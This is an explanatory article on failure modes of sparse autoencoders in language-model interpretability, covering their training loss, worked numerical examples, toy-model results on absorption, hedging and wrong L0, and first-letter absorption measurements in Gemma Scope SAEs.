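# Failure modes of sparse autoencoders: misdrawn concept boundaries, missing concepts and manual correction

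## What sparse autoencoders do and what was hoped of them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a larger network's internal state as a sum of a few parts, which researchers hope people can interpret. Researchers use it mainly on language models. It trains without labels, so nobody specifies in advance which concepts it should look for. The idea comes from sparse coding, which neuroscientists and signal-processing researchers developed in the 1990s to describe images and other signals as sums of a few basic patterns. Two groups applied the idea to language models in 2023. By 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI had scaled it up to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*).

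Enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders has since cooled. The parts they find often don't match the concepts people look for. A part may miss cases it should cover or mix two concepts, and some concepts get no part at all. How much this matters depends on what people wanted from the method.

### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each layer, it represents each token as a vector (a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers) called the token's activation. In a transformer, the standard architecture, each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream. SAE researchers usually take activations from this stream or from the output of one component inside a layer.

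Anyone with access to the model can inspect all these numbers, but few of them are informative on their own. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The usual response is to look for directions instead of single coordinates. This assumes that a model stores each feature, meaning a property it represents, as a direction in the space of activations, and that an activation is roughly a weighted sum of these directions: x ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, where φ₁ is the direction of the first feature and α₁ measures how strongly that feature is present. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of this claim, in which every concept works this way, from a weak one, in which only some do. There is decent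 evidence for the weak version, but a growing list of counterexamples to the strong one. These counterexamples are a problem for SAEs because an SAE can only output a sum of directions.

A space of d dimensions can hold only d directions at exact right angles to one another, but far more that are nearly so. If few features are present at a time, the small overlaps between these directions cause little interference. The superposition hypothesis holds that language models store many more features than they have dimensions in this way. Each neuron would then take part in many features, which would explain why a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark of artificial activations, imitates superposition by packing 16,384 features into 768 dimensions.

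Superposition is not the only possible explanation, though. Bricken and colleagues consider a single on-off neuron and four equally common features that never occur together and that each predict a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss is about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires for two features, even though nothing is in superposition.

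### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE tries to undo superposition, and it does so in two steps. The encoder takes an activation x and computes one number for each of the SAE's units, which researchers call latents:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

E is a matrix with one row per latent, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. A latent fires when its entry in z is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from z:

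x̂ = Dz + b

Each column of D is one latent's direction, a vector of length one. The decoder multiplies each direction by the latent's entry in z and adds up the results. The full set of directions is the dictionary, and the number of latents is the SAE's width. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to minimise the following loss, averaged over a great many activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

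The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which grows with the total activation of the latents and is weighted by λ. The directions need a fixed length because training could otherwise lower the penalty without making z sparser, by shrinking z and lengthening the directions to compensate.

For example, an SAE for activations with two coordinates might have three latents, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). Suppose the encoder's rows equal these directions, every entry of c is −0.5, and b is zero. For the activation (3, 1), the encoder computes 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 for the first latent and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the second. For the third, it computes −2.6 − 0.5 = −3.1, which ReLU turns into 0. The decoder returns 2.5 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 1) = (2.5, 0.5). The squared error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 and the latents' values add up to 3, so the loss is 0.5 +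 3λ.

If the second latent had been inactive, the reconstruction would be (2.5, 0), the error 1.25 and the loss 1.25 + 2.5λ. For any λ above 1.5, this loss is lower than the loss with the second latent active, even though the activation has a component along the second direction.

Researchers wanted SAEs to find interpretable directions, but they had no mathematical definition of interpretability to put in the loss, so they optimised for sparse directions instead. Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of networks, called this a "very important and weird logical leap" in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. The rationale is that a real concept is irrelevant to most text and matters a lot to a little of it, while an arbitrary direction mixes many concepts and is weakly present nearly everywhere. But a direction can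 be sparse without being interpretable, or the reverse, and much of the trouble with SAEs starts with this mismatch.

The encoder is also deliberately weak. Recovering the exact terms of a sparse sum is computationally hard, and Bricken and colleagues worried that a stronger algorithm might find features that the language model itself cannot access.

The size of an SAE's output is described by its width and its L0, the average number of latents that fire on a token. In the example, two latents fire. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a layer of 512 neurons, with widths from 512 to 131,072. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that about 100,000 was a common width and that the largest SAE he had seen had 12 or 16 million latents. In a poorly tuned SAE, 10 to 50% of the latents may be dead, meaning that they fire almost never or not at all.

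SAE variants differ mostly in how they keep L0 low. An L1 SAE uses the penalty above, which also shrinks latents' values below their proper size. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest values on each token and sets the rest to zero, so with k = 1 the example would lose its second latent regardless of the reconstruction error. A BatchTopK SAE keeps an average of k values per token across a whole batch, so a complicated token can use more latents than a simple one. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent and zeroes any value that does not exceed it. Barez and colleagues caution that a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error does not reliably improve results on practical tasks.

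### How latents get their names

Training gives each latent a direction but no label. To find out what a latent stands for, a researcher runs a lot of text through the model, collects the passages on which the latent fires most strongly and looks for what they have in common. With 100,000 latents, nobody does this by hand, so a language model reads the passages and writes a label.

Another test then scores the label. In the version used by *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), a model receives the label and unseen passages, some that activate the latent and some random ones that do not, and has to predict which are which. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) uses no label. A model sees five passages, four of which activate the latent, and has to pick out the one that does not.

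All of these methods start from the latent's own firings, so they are good at showing whether it fires only on its apparent concept but poor at showing whether it misses cases of that concept. The random passages hardly help when the concept is rare, because almost none of them will contain a case that the latent missed.

A small example illustrates the difference and introduces the standard measures of detection. Suppose a latent seems to detect words that start with S. Its value is 5 on *snake*, 3 on *sun*, 2 on *salt*, and 0 on *short* and *seven*. Among five words with other initials, its value is 1 on *city* and 0 on *river*, *table*, *green* and *cloud*.

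- Precision is the share of firings that are correct: 3 out of 4, or 0.75.
- Recall is the share of true cases that the latent catches: 3 out of 5, or 0.6.
- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), here 0.67. It is low if either one is low.
- AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) uses the values themselves. It is the chance that a random true case scores higher than a random false one, with ties counting half. Of the 25 possible pairs, the S-word wins 15, ties 8 and loses 2, which gives 19 ÷ 25 = 0.76. Guessing would give 0.5.

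Someone who reads a feature's strongest activations sees *snake*, *sun* and *salt* and labels the feature "starts with S", but the list never includes *short* or *seven*, which also start with S.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, checked whether this happens in practice. They had a language model write new text with the same properties as a latent's activating examples, then tested whether the latent fired on it. Many latents that looked interpretable fired unreliably on the new text. Human raters confirmed that this text resembled the original examples, so the misses were not due to poor test text. The paper calls this reliability "sensitivity", and its average fell as SAEs got wider, across seven variants. Sensitivity is similar to recall, but it is measured on text like the latent's own activating examples, which may already leave out part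 of the concept.

### Probes, ablation and steering

Measuring recall properly requires an independent list of true cases. *SynthSAEBench* has one because it uses features built for the benchmark, and it can score every latent as a classifier for the feature it matches best. No such list exists for a real language model, so researchers instead use concepts they can label and compare latents with a linear probe.

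To build a linear probe, a researcher collects activations, labels each one for whether the concept is present, and fits a weighted sum of the coordinates that separates the two groups. A dense probe may use every coordinate. A k-sparse probe works on the SAE's latents and may use only k of them, so with k = 1 it tests whether any single latent tracks the concept. When a dense probe succeeds and a k-sparse probe fails, the activation carries the information but no small group of latents does. The SAE may have missed something that the language model represents, or the model may have no single feature for the concept and the probe combines many others.

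Probes are used for detection. To test whether a latent affects what the model does, researchers use ablation and steering. Ablation sets the latent to zero, which removes its direction from the sum, and measures how the model's output changes. In the numerical example, ablating the second latent changes the reconstruction from (2.5, 0.5) to (2.5, 0). Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model writes. In the well-known example of Golden Gate Claude, Anthropic increased a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge until the model mentioned the bridge in almost every answer. Nanda recalled to 80,000 Hours that its recipe for spaghetti and meatballs listed the bridge as an ingredient.

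### Three hopes

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues of Nanda's team reported that SAE latents did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful requests. An argument followed on X about what this proved, and Sam Marks of Anthropic copied it to the Alignment Forum. In that exchange, Nanda distinguished three hopes people had had for SAEs: that they would find "unknown unknowns", represent concepts crisply, and decompose activations completely.

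The most modest hope for SAEs is that they will find concepts nobody thought to look for, which a probe cannot do because it detects only what somebody chose to label. Even in the tiny model studied in *Towards Monosemanticity*, there were three separate latents for Base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits, and one of them picked out strings that encode ordinary text. If an SAE has no latent for a surprising concept, researchers get no hint that the concept is there. Latents that look meaningful but are not also hinder discovery, because researchers waste time following them up. Other errors matter less, since a latent that catches 60% of its cases can still suggest an idea to test by other means. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) defend SAEs on this basis in *Position*, arguing that the method may be weak for acting on known concepts but still strong for discovering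 new ones.

A latent is crisp if it fires on every case of one concept and on nothing else. Bricken and colleagues wrote that a good decomposition should let users monitor a network for a specific feature, and a latent that misses two cases in five is a poor monitor. Badly drawn concept boundaries threaten crispness. In absorption, a general latent doesn't fire on some of its cases because a more specific latent has taken over its direction. In hedging, a latent blends correlated features because the SAE is too narrow to give each its own. In splitting, several narrower latents in a wider SAE replace one latent from a smaller SAE, which is a problem if the user wanted the broad concept and now has to reassemble it.

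The greatest hope for SAEs was a complete decomposition of the model's computation. This hope assumes that a big enough catalogue of features would describe everything the model computes, an assumption that the essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* spells out. Marks remarks that many people, maybe most, saw SAEs as a step towards "enumerative safety", a plan that depends on an exhaustive and highly accurate account of the model's computation. A single omission can make such a plan fail. Reconstruction error can too, because whatever it contains belongs to no latent and is therefore missing from the catalogue.

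There may be no single correct list of features for SAEs to find. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that SAEs do not recover a unique and complete list of atomic features, and Smith and colleagues doubt that a set of "true concepts" exists. Marks's hopes for SAEs never depended on such a list. He had treated them as a fancy form of clustering with a loose connection to the model's mechanisms, and thought that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, a vague and approximate version should be useful already.

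## Why training misdraws concept boundaries in toy models

When a latent behaves oddly in a language model, it is hard to tell whether the model or the SAE is the cause. Toy models avoid this problem. The experimenter invents some features, gives each one a direction and a firing rate, and adds up the directions of the active features. The experimenter then trains an SAE on these sums and can see every error it makes.

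These experiments show that SAEs can get concepts wrong even when the features are perfectly linear and sparse. Usually the wrong dictionary has a lower loss than the right one, so more training doesn't help.

### Absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) give the simplest demonstration in *A is for Absorption*. They created four orthogonal features in a 50-dimensional space. One fired on 25% of activations and the other three on 5% each, always with a strength of 1. They trained an SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty on 100 million of these activations. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly.

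They then changed one of the rare features so that it could fire only when the common feature did, though it still fired on 5% of activations overall. Many concepts are nested like this. For example, "short" is one of many words that start with S. Researchers call the broader feature the parent and the narrower one the child. The SAE still recovered the two unrelated features, but when the child was present, its latent now fired without the parent's. The decoder direction of the child's latent had become a mixture of parent and child.

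Chanin and colleagues call such latents "gerrymandered", after electoral districts whose borders are bent around particular neighbourhoods. The earlier S-word latent, which missed "short" and "seven", is an example. In the toy model, the parent's latent has perfect precision, but it fires on only 20% of activations while the parent fires on 25%, so its recall is 0.8.

The sparsity penalty causes absorption. Let p and c be the parent's and child's directions, which are orthogonal and of length one. When both features fire, the activation is p + c. An SAE with a clean latent for each feature gives both latents a value of 1, so the L1 penalty is 2. An SAE with absorption has a unit-length latent with direction (p + c)/√2, which reconstructs p + c alone with a value of √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, but absorption cuts the L1 penalty by almost 30% and halves the number of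 active latents.

Merging the two features in one latent works only because the rare feature never fires without the common one. When the features were independent, the rare one fired without the common one three-quarters of the time, so a merged latent would have added some of the common feature to activations that contained none of it.

Chanin and colleagues also prove that training can slide into absorption gradually. They use a number δ that runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption), and set the two latents as follows:

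- The parent's latent has encoder p − δc and decoder p.
- The child's latent has encoder c and decoder c + δp.

If only the parent fires, the activation is p. The parent's latent has value 1, the child's has value 0, and the decoder returns p. If both fire, the parent's latent has value 1 − δ and the child's has value 1. The decoder returns (1 − δ)p + (c + δp), which is again p + c. So the reconstruction is perfect for every δ. The expected L1 cost is

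P(parent alone) + P(both) × (2 − δ)

This falls steadily as δ rises, as long as the child fires at all. Gradient descent changes the weights in whatever direction lowers the loss, so it pushes δ towards 1.

In the proof, the child's decoder direction can grow longer than one, so the sparsity penalty for an activation with both features falls from 2 to 1. If the direction must keep a length of one, the penalty is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²). This still falls as δ increases, but only from 2 to 1.41, so the incentive is weaker but remains.

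Real features are messier than this, so Chanin and colleagues also tested more complicated cases. When the parent's strength varied, one merged latent could no longer represent both features in the right amounts, and the parent's latent fired weakly to make up the difference. Its value was 0.22 when both features had strength 1, 0.12 when the parent's strength was 0.9, and 0 when it was 0.75. In another test, where 5% of the child's firings happened without the parent, the parent's latent fell to 0.67 when both features were present. They call these cases partial absorption. They also found clear absorption in a BatchTopK SAE, which limits the number of active latents instead of using an L1 penalty. Under that limit, covering two features with one latent frees another latent for something else.

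This proof compares the correct dictionary with only one family of alternatives. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) proves a more general result for dictionaries with an L1 penalty and directions of length one. In an optimal dictionary, no latent fires only when another is active. Separate latents for "dog" and "labrador" break this rule unless they point in the same direction. Training can satisfy the rule by replacing the "dog" latent with one for each breed, which is splitting. It can also restrict the "dog" latent to dogs that no other latent covers, which is absorption. Both make the categories mutually exclusive, so absorption is a kind of splitting with a leftover category.

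Dorrell also shows that splitting has no natural end. Suppose an activation lies 3 units along one latent's direction and 4 units along another's, and the two directions are perpendicular. Using both latents gives an L1 penalty of 7, but a single new latent pointing straight at the activation gives a penalty of 5. With unlimited width, the dictionary with the lowest L1 penalty can therefore have one latent per data point, however trivial the differences between the points.

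*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proves that nested concepts create absorbed patterns at partial minima of the loss, where changing only the encoder or only the decoder does not lower the loss. In its example, one latent fires on border collies and another on the other three dog breeds. Training could get stuck at such a point even if a better solution existed.

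*HiPACE* (2026) compares the training loss from coding k active child concepts separately with the loss from using one latent for the whole family. The single latent gives a lower loss, so training favours merging the family, once the sparsity penalty exceeds α²k/(k − 1), where α is the size of what remains of each child after subtracting the family's direction. For α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 with two active children and approaches 0.25 as the number of active children grows. *HiPACE* also calls this absorption, but here the specific concepts go missing and the general one remains.

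### Hedging

In the absorption experiment, the SAE had enough latents for every feature. A different error appears when it has too few. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studied the smallest possible case, with two features at right angles and an SAE with a single latent. The latent often mixes the two features, when ideally it would represent only one.

A version with no offsets and a tied latent, whose encoder and decoder use the same direction, is simple enough to solve by hand. Suppose the parent fires alone on 30% of activations, parent and child fire together on 10%, and neither fires on the rest. Let the latent's direction be ap + bc, with a² + b² = 1 so that its length is one. The squared errors are as follows:

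- When the parent fires alone, the error is 1 − a², which equals b².
- When both fire, the error is 2 − (a + b)², which equals 1 − 2ab.

The expected error is therefore 0.3b² + 0.1(1 − 2ab).

A latent for the parent alone has a = 1 and b = 0. Its error is 0 when the parent fires alone and 1 when both features fire, so its expected error is 0.100. The expected error is lowest, at about 0.070, when a ≈ 0.96 and b ≈ 0.29. This mixed latent raises the error to about 0.08 in the more common case, when the parent fires alone, but lowers it to about 0.45 when both features fire.

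A small amount of mixing gives a net benefit no matter how rarely the child fires. When b is small, the harm grows with b² while the benefit grows with b, so the harm is negligible compared with the benefit.

A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't solve this, because the mixed latent fires on the same activations as the clean one. In the experiments, a stronger penalty helped only when the features were positively correlated but could also fire separately. In that case, hedging was clear with an L1 coefficient of 0.001 and absent with 0.1. When the features tended not to fire together, the latent included a negative amount of the second feature, and a stronger penalty made no difference. When the features were independent, the latent was clean, but the decoder's offset included the second feature at its average strength of 0.2.

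Correlation alone caused no problems once the SAE had two latents. Dorrell's theory explains why nested features are harder to separate. If a dictionary has a latent for "dog" but none for "labrador", the optimal "dog" latent includes some of the labrador direction, even when the dog and labrador directions are at right angles.

Absorption and hedging both mix features, but they differ in almost every other respect:

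| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Pressure for sparsity | Pressure for low reconstruction error |
| Relation between features | One fires only, or almost only, with the other | Any correlation, positive or negative |
| Available latents | One for each feature | Too few for all the features |
| Encoder and decoder | Asymmetric: the parent's encoder subtracts the child, and the child's decoder adds the parent | Symmetric: the same mixture appears in both |
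| Effect of a wider SAE | Gets worse | Gets better |

The trade-off in the last row makes it hard to choose an SAE's width, because a narrower SAE has less absorption but more hedging, and a wider one has the reverse. Chanin and colleagues expect hedging to be the norm, since even very wide SAEs probably have fewer latents than the language model has features, and most features correlate with other features.

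### Too few or too many active latents

Widening an SAE doesn't help if too few latents can fire at once. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) tested this with five orthogonal features, each active 40% of the time, so two were active on average. One feature was positively correlated with the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five.

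With the L0 lowered to 1.8, training that started from the correct solution moved away from it. The latents for the other four features each picked up some of the feature they were correlated with. When the correlations were negative, they picked up a negative amount of it. Negative correlations are common in language because most topics have nothing to do with each other. A latent for French poetry might therefore include a meaningless negative component of a Harry Potter feature.

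A larger toy model had 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features, and the latents for common features were the worst. With an L0 of 18, some latents were also mixtures, but many were correct. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then built an SAE by hand from the true features, with the same L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the SAE with the wrong features. They prove more generally that if the L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the reconstruction error.

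This undermines a standard way to compare SAEs, which is to plot reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the design with the lower curve. When L0 is below the true value, this test would rank an SAE with misdrawn concept boundaries above a perfect one.

Starting with L0 too low also does more lasting damage than starting with it too high. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso lowered L0 gradually from 20 to 11 during training, the SAE learned the correct features. When they raised it from 2 to 11, many latents stayed wrong.

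Nobody knows the true L0 for a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest estimating it from how much the decoder's directions overlap, since latents that mix in the same features point in similar directions. In the toy model, the average overlap was lowest at the true L0 of 11. In SAEs for the small language models Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, the overlap rose sharply once the L0 dropped below about 200, and k-sparse probes worked best near that point. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so they may be too sparse.

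The evidence for any exact L0 is weaker. Some of the overlap curves were nearly flat over a wide range, so the measure is better at ruling out an L0 that is clearly too low than at finding the best one. There may also be no single best L0, since some latents in Gemma seemed cleaner at 750 than at 200 while others seemed more mixed.

### How sparse the features need to be

The experiments above put the features at right angles, which leaves out the superposition that SAEs are meant to undo. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) worked out what an optimal SAE does when features have to share dimensions.

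One of their examples has three features in two dimensions. Feature A lies along one axis, while B and C point in opposite directions along the other. If A has strength 0.5, B has 1.0 and C has 0.8, then B and C mostly cancel and the activation is (0.5, 0.2). The SAE returns 0.5 for A, 0.2 for B and 0 for C, so it misses C and makes A look stronger than B, even though B was the strongest feature.

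B with strength 0.2 and no C would produce exactly the same activation, so neither an SAE nor any other method could tell the two cases apart from the activation alone.

The SAE makes a worse error in another example, where three features point in directions 120 degrees apart on a plane, with strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. It returns 0.3, 0 and 0. Strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 would have rebuilt the activation exactly, so the SAE dropped the second feature even though the activation still contained evidence of it.

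Cui and colleagues prove that these errors disappear if the features are extremely sparse, because almost no activation then contains more than one feature and features rarely interfere with each other. When features are less sparse, full recovery is not guaranteed. But the theory assumes a tied SAE with no offsets and no sparsity penalty, independent features, and directions that never overlap positively. Real SAEs and features don't meet these assumptions. The result is good evidence that interference can hide features, but it doesn't show how sparse features must be in practice.

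### The shapes an encoder can draw

Even with the right width and L0, an encoder can only draw certain kinds of boundary. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires if a weighted sum of the coordinates exceeds a threshold, so it fires on everything to one side of a flat surface, a region called a half-space. A TopK latent's value must also be among the k largest, so its region depends on the other latents. These regions are wedges, or pyramids in higher dimensions, that separate concepts by angle.

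*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when concepts don't fit these shapes. The test data were clusters of points on a plane, each standing for a concept. A straight line could cut off the clusters far from the origin, but not the closer ones. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 of 1 on a far cluster and never more than about 0.5 on a near one. TopK latents did somewhat poorly on both, though the best one captured the far cluster quite well.

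TopK is also limited because it allows the same number of latents for every activation. Hindupur and colleagues built five clusters that varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. A TopK SAE explained 80% of the variation in a cluster only when k was larger than the number of dimensions the cluster varied along. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs performed better, since they can use more latents for complicated concepts. So an SAE's design affects which concepts it can find, and two designs with similar reconstruction errors may not be interchangeable. However, the concepts in these tests never occurred together, which is rarely true of concepts in language.

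Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, give exact conditions for when ReLU SAEs can separate a concept from everything else. They treat a concept as a set of points and look at its convex hull, the shape of a tight wrapping around those points. One latent can separate a concept only if the concept's hull doesn't touch the hull of everything else. A group of latents that must all fire together can separate any concept whose hull contains no outside points, even if the two hulls overlap.

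A ring around a disc fails both tests, since any hull that contains the ring also contains the disc. Adding more latents doesn't help. Nested concepts can have this shape, for example if the activations for other dogs surround those for labradors. Zhang and colleagues stress that their conditions concern what an SAE can represent, and training may still fail to find a boundary that the encoder could draw.

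### Curved concepts

Some concepts have no natural boundary because they vary continuously. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts in which only one thing changed, such as the day, the temperature or a colour. The activations formed smooth curves and surfaces, called manifolds. For instance, the days of the week formed a loop. Moving an activation along one of these shapes changed the model's output smoothly, so the shapes matter to its behaviour.

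A latent has only one straight direction, so an SAE needs several latents to cover a curve. In the tidiest solution, which Bhalla and colleagues call capture, a small fixed group of latents fires for every point and acts as a set of coordinates. In shattering, each latent covers its own stretch of the curve. In dilution, which lies between the two, many latents cover overlapping stretches, and no small group describes the whole curve.

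An L1 penalty discourages capture for the same reason that it favours absorption. If the seven days of the week are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1, an SAE could represent them all with four latents, one for each end of two perpendicular axes. But the activations for a day between the axes would add up to as much as about 1.4. If each day has its own latent, only that latent fires, with an activation of 1, so the penalty is lower.

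Bhalla and colleagues tested SAEs without an L1 penalty. They mixed 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, in a 128-dimensional space and trained TopK SAEs with a width of 512 on the mixtures. The SAEs captured the shapes best when k was about 4. Smaller values of k led to shattering, and larger values led to dilution.

They then trained five types of SAE on Llama-3.1-8B and found dilution. In most of the SAEs, some latents for calendar years fired every ten years, following the final digit, while others carried information about the decade. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary by Goodfire, the company behind much of this research, describes one latent for cold weather and another for extreme heat at opposite ends of the same curve. Both labels are accurate, but someone who read them separately wouldn't learn that the model has a temperature scale.

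Unlike the other failures, this one doesn't necessarily lose information. If the reconstruction is good, the latents together still preserve the curve. The error is treating each latent as a complete concept.

### From invented features to real ones

Toy models can't show how often these failures happen in a language model, because they have a few dozen features at most and the experimenter picks the firing rates and correlations. The absorption experiment shows what training does to a child feature that always appears with its parent, but not how many of a language model's features are nested this way or how much recall the parents' latents lose.

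The toy-model results also depend on there being a single correct list of features. Evidence from Leask and colleagues suggests that a real model may not have one. In that case, an SAE can be judged right or wrong only against a concept that somebody has chosen to look for.

Most of the proofs also describe the best possible dictionary, which training may not reach. Even with a good dictionary, a simple encoder may be unable to produce the best values. Dorrell therefore checked whether the rule against latents that fire only while another is active holds in a real SAE. Among about 3,700 latents of an SAE for GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, no pair broke the rule on the kind of text used in training. Some pairs broke it on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. On French Wikipedia, for example, a latent for French loan words fired so widely that it was active whenever a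 latent for a point of grammar fired.

So the SAE had arranged its latents as the theory predicts, but only for the data it had trained on. The check compares latents only with one another, so it can't establish whether GPT-2 itself has nested features that the SAE separated. Testing for that requires a concept that people can label independently, such as a word's first letter.

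## Missed, split and mixed concepts in language models

### The first-letter test

Researchers usually measure absorption in language models by checking how well an SAE's latents track the first letters of words. Chanin and colleagues designed this test and ran it on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. They used Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on the Gemma 2 models.

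Spelling is a good test for SAEs because the labels are exact and nobody has to write them by hand. People can disagree about whether a request is harmful, but not about whether "short" starts with S. The language model must also be able to identify first letters, since otherwise a concept missing from the SAE may be missing from the model too. Gemma-2-2B is good at naming the first letter of tokens of any length, although it gets worse at spelling whole tokens as they get longer.

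The prompt contains a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and ends with an unsolved one, such as "dog has the first letter:". Chanin and colleagues recorded the activation at the token "dog" and trained a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the tokens, keeping the rest for testing. For each letter, they then picked the latent whose encoder direction had the highest cosine similarity to the probe's direction. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Usually one or two latents stood out, and picking the best single latent with a k-sparse probe gave nearly identical results.

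No SAE matched the probes. The letter latents had high precision but low recall when L0 was low, and the reverse when it was high. Average F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model's layers and 50 to 100 in the second half.

Results for individual letters varied a lot around these averages. The latent for Z, a rare letter, did best at the lowest L0, while latents for some other letters did best at an L0 of around 30 to 50. These values are all well below the L0 of about 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated for the same model from the overlap between decoder directions. So the best L0 seems to depend on both the concept and the measure.

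### The word that the S latent missed

One SAE for layer 3, with a width of about 16,000 and an L0 of 59, has a latent that seems to detect words starting with S (latent 6510, with an F1 of 0.81). It fires on most S-words but not on "short", even though the probe classifies "short" correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants such as "short" and "SHORT", fires instead.

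If this is absorption, latent 1085 should carry some of the "starts with S" direction, and it does. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on other S-words, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction to the activation.

Chanin and colleagues used two ablations to check whether the model relies on this. They measured the model's logit (its raw score) for the correct letter minus its average logit for the other letters. They also added the SAE's reconstruction error back to its output, so that inserting the SAE would not itself change the model's answer.

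The first ablation set each latent to zero in turn on the word "short". Removing latent 1085 lowered the measure by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect above 0.5. This drop could have come from losing information about which word to spell, rather than information about its first letter. The second ablation therefore removed the part of latent 1085's direction that lies along the S probe before ablating the rest. Ablating the rest had no significant effect, so the original drop came from the S component.

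They also tried to change the model's answer by setting the latent for a word's true first letter to zero and turning on the latent for another letter. With the best SAEs in layers 7 to 9, this often worked, but the answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption could explain the failures, since setting the main S latent to zero can't remove first-letter information that another latent supplies, but they didn't test this explanation.

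### When splitting is harmless

A letter can also have more than one good latent. In an SAE for layer 0, latent 7112 fires on tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and latent 7657 on tokens that start with a capital "L". Each has poor recall for the letter as a whole, but together they cover it well, so it would be misleading to count the tokens that either one misses as absorption.

Chanin and colleagues detect such cases with k-sparse probes. They start with the best single latent and add more, one at a time. If an extra latent raises F1 by more than 0.03, they count it as part of a split. For L, the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08, and each further latent added less than 0.01. For N, which had not split, each extra latent added less than 0.01. Choosing the threshold takes judgement, but they report that values from 0.01 to 0.05 work well.

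Splitting was more common in SAEs with a low L0. It does little harm when the pieces are easy to find and have obvious boundaries, as with capital and lower-case letters. Someone studying capitalisation might prefer two latents to one. Absorption is harder to deal with because the boundary is arbitrary. Someone looking at latent 6510 would be unlikely to guess that its concept was "starts with S, except for *short*".

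### Counting absorbed words

To find out how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues first identify all the latents among which a letter has split. They then look for words that the probe classifies correctly but on which every one of these latents is silent. Absorption is only one possible reason for the silence, so they estimate the effect of ablating each of the other latents on the word. A word counts as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect meets two conditions:

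- Its cosine similarity with the letter's probe is above 0.025.
- Its effect on the logit measure is at least 1.0 larger than that of the next latent.

The absorption rate is then

absorption rate = absorbed words ÷ words the probe classifies correctly

Suppose the probe correctly identifies 500 S-words, the S latents miss 60 of them, and 40 of those 60 meet both conditions. The absorption rate is 40 ÷ 500, or 8%, although the latents miss 12% of the words.

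Both thresholds come from inspecting examples by hand. The first is only a quick way to discard latents unrelated to spelling, since absorbing latents typically have a similarity of 0.05 to 0.15. The second picks out cases where a single latent is clearly responsible, and Chanin and colleagues expect any value from 0.5 to 3.0 to work about as well.

This measure probably undercounts absorption. It leaves out words for which two or more latents share the letter's direction, and words on which the main latent still fires weakly, which is the partial absorption seen in toy models. It also works only up to layer 17 of the model's 26. Around layer 18, the model's attention heads, which copy information between tokens, move the first letter from the word to the position where the model writes its answer. After that, ablating a latent at the original word has almost no effect, whether or not it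 has absorbed the letter.

Even with these restrictions, Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of Gemma Scope SAEs and the L1 and TopK SAEs they trained on other models. The absorption rate was higher in wider SAEs and in those with a lower L0, as the toy models predict. It also varied widely between letters, with no obvious pattern across layers.

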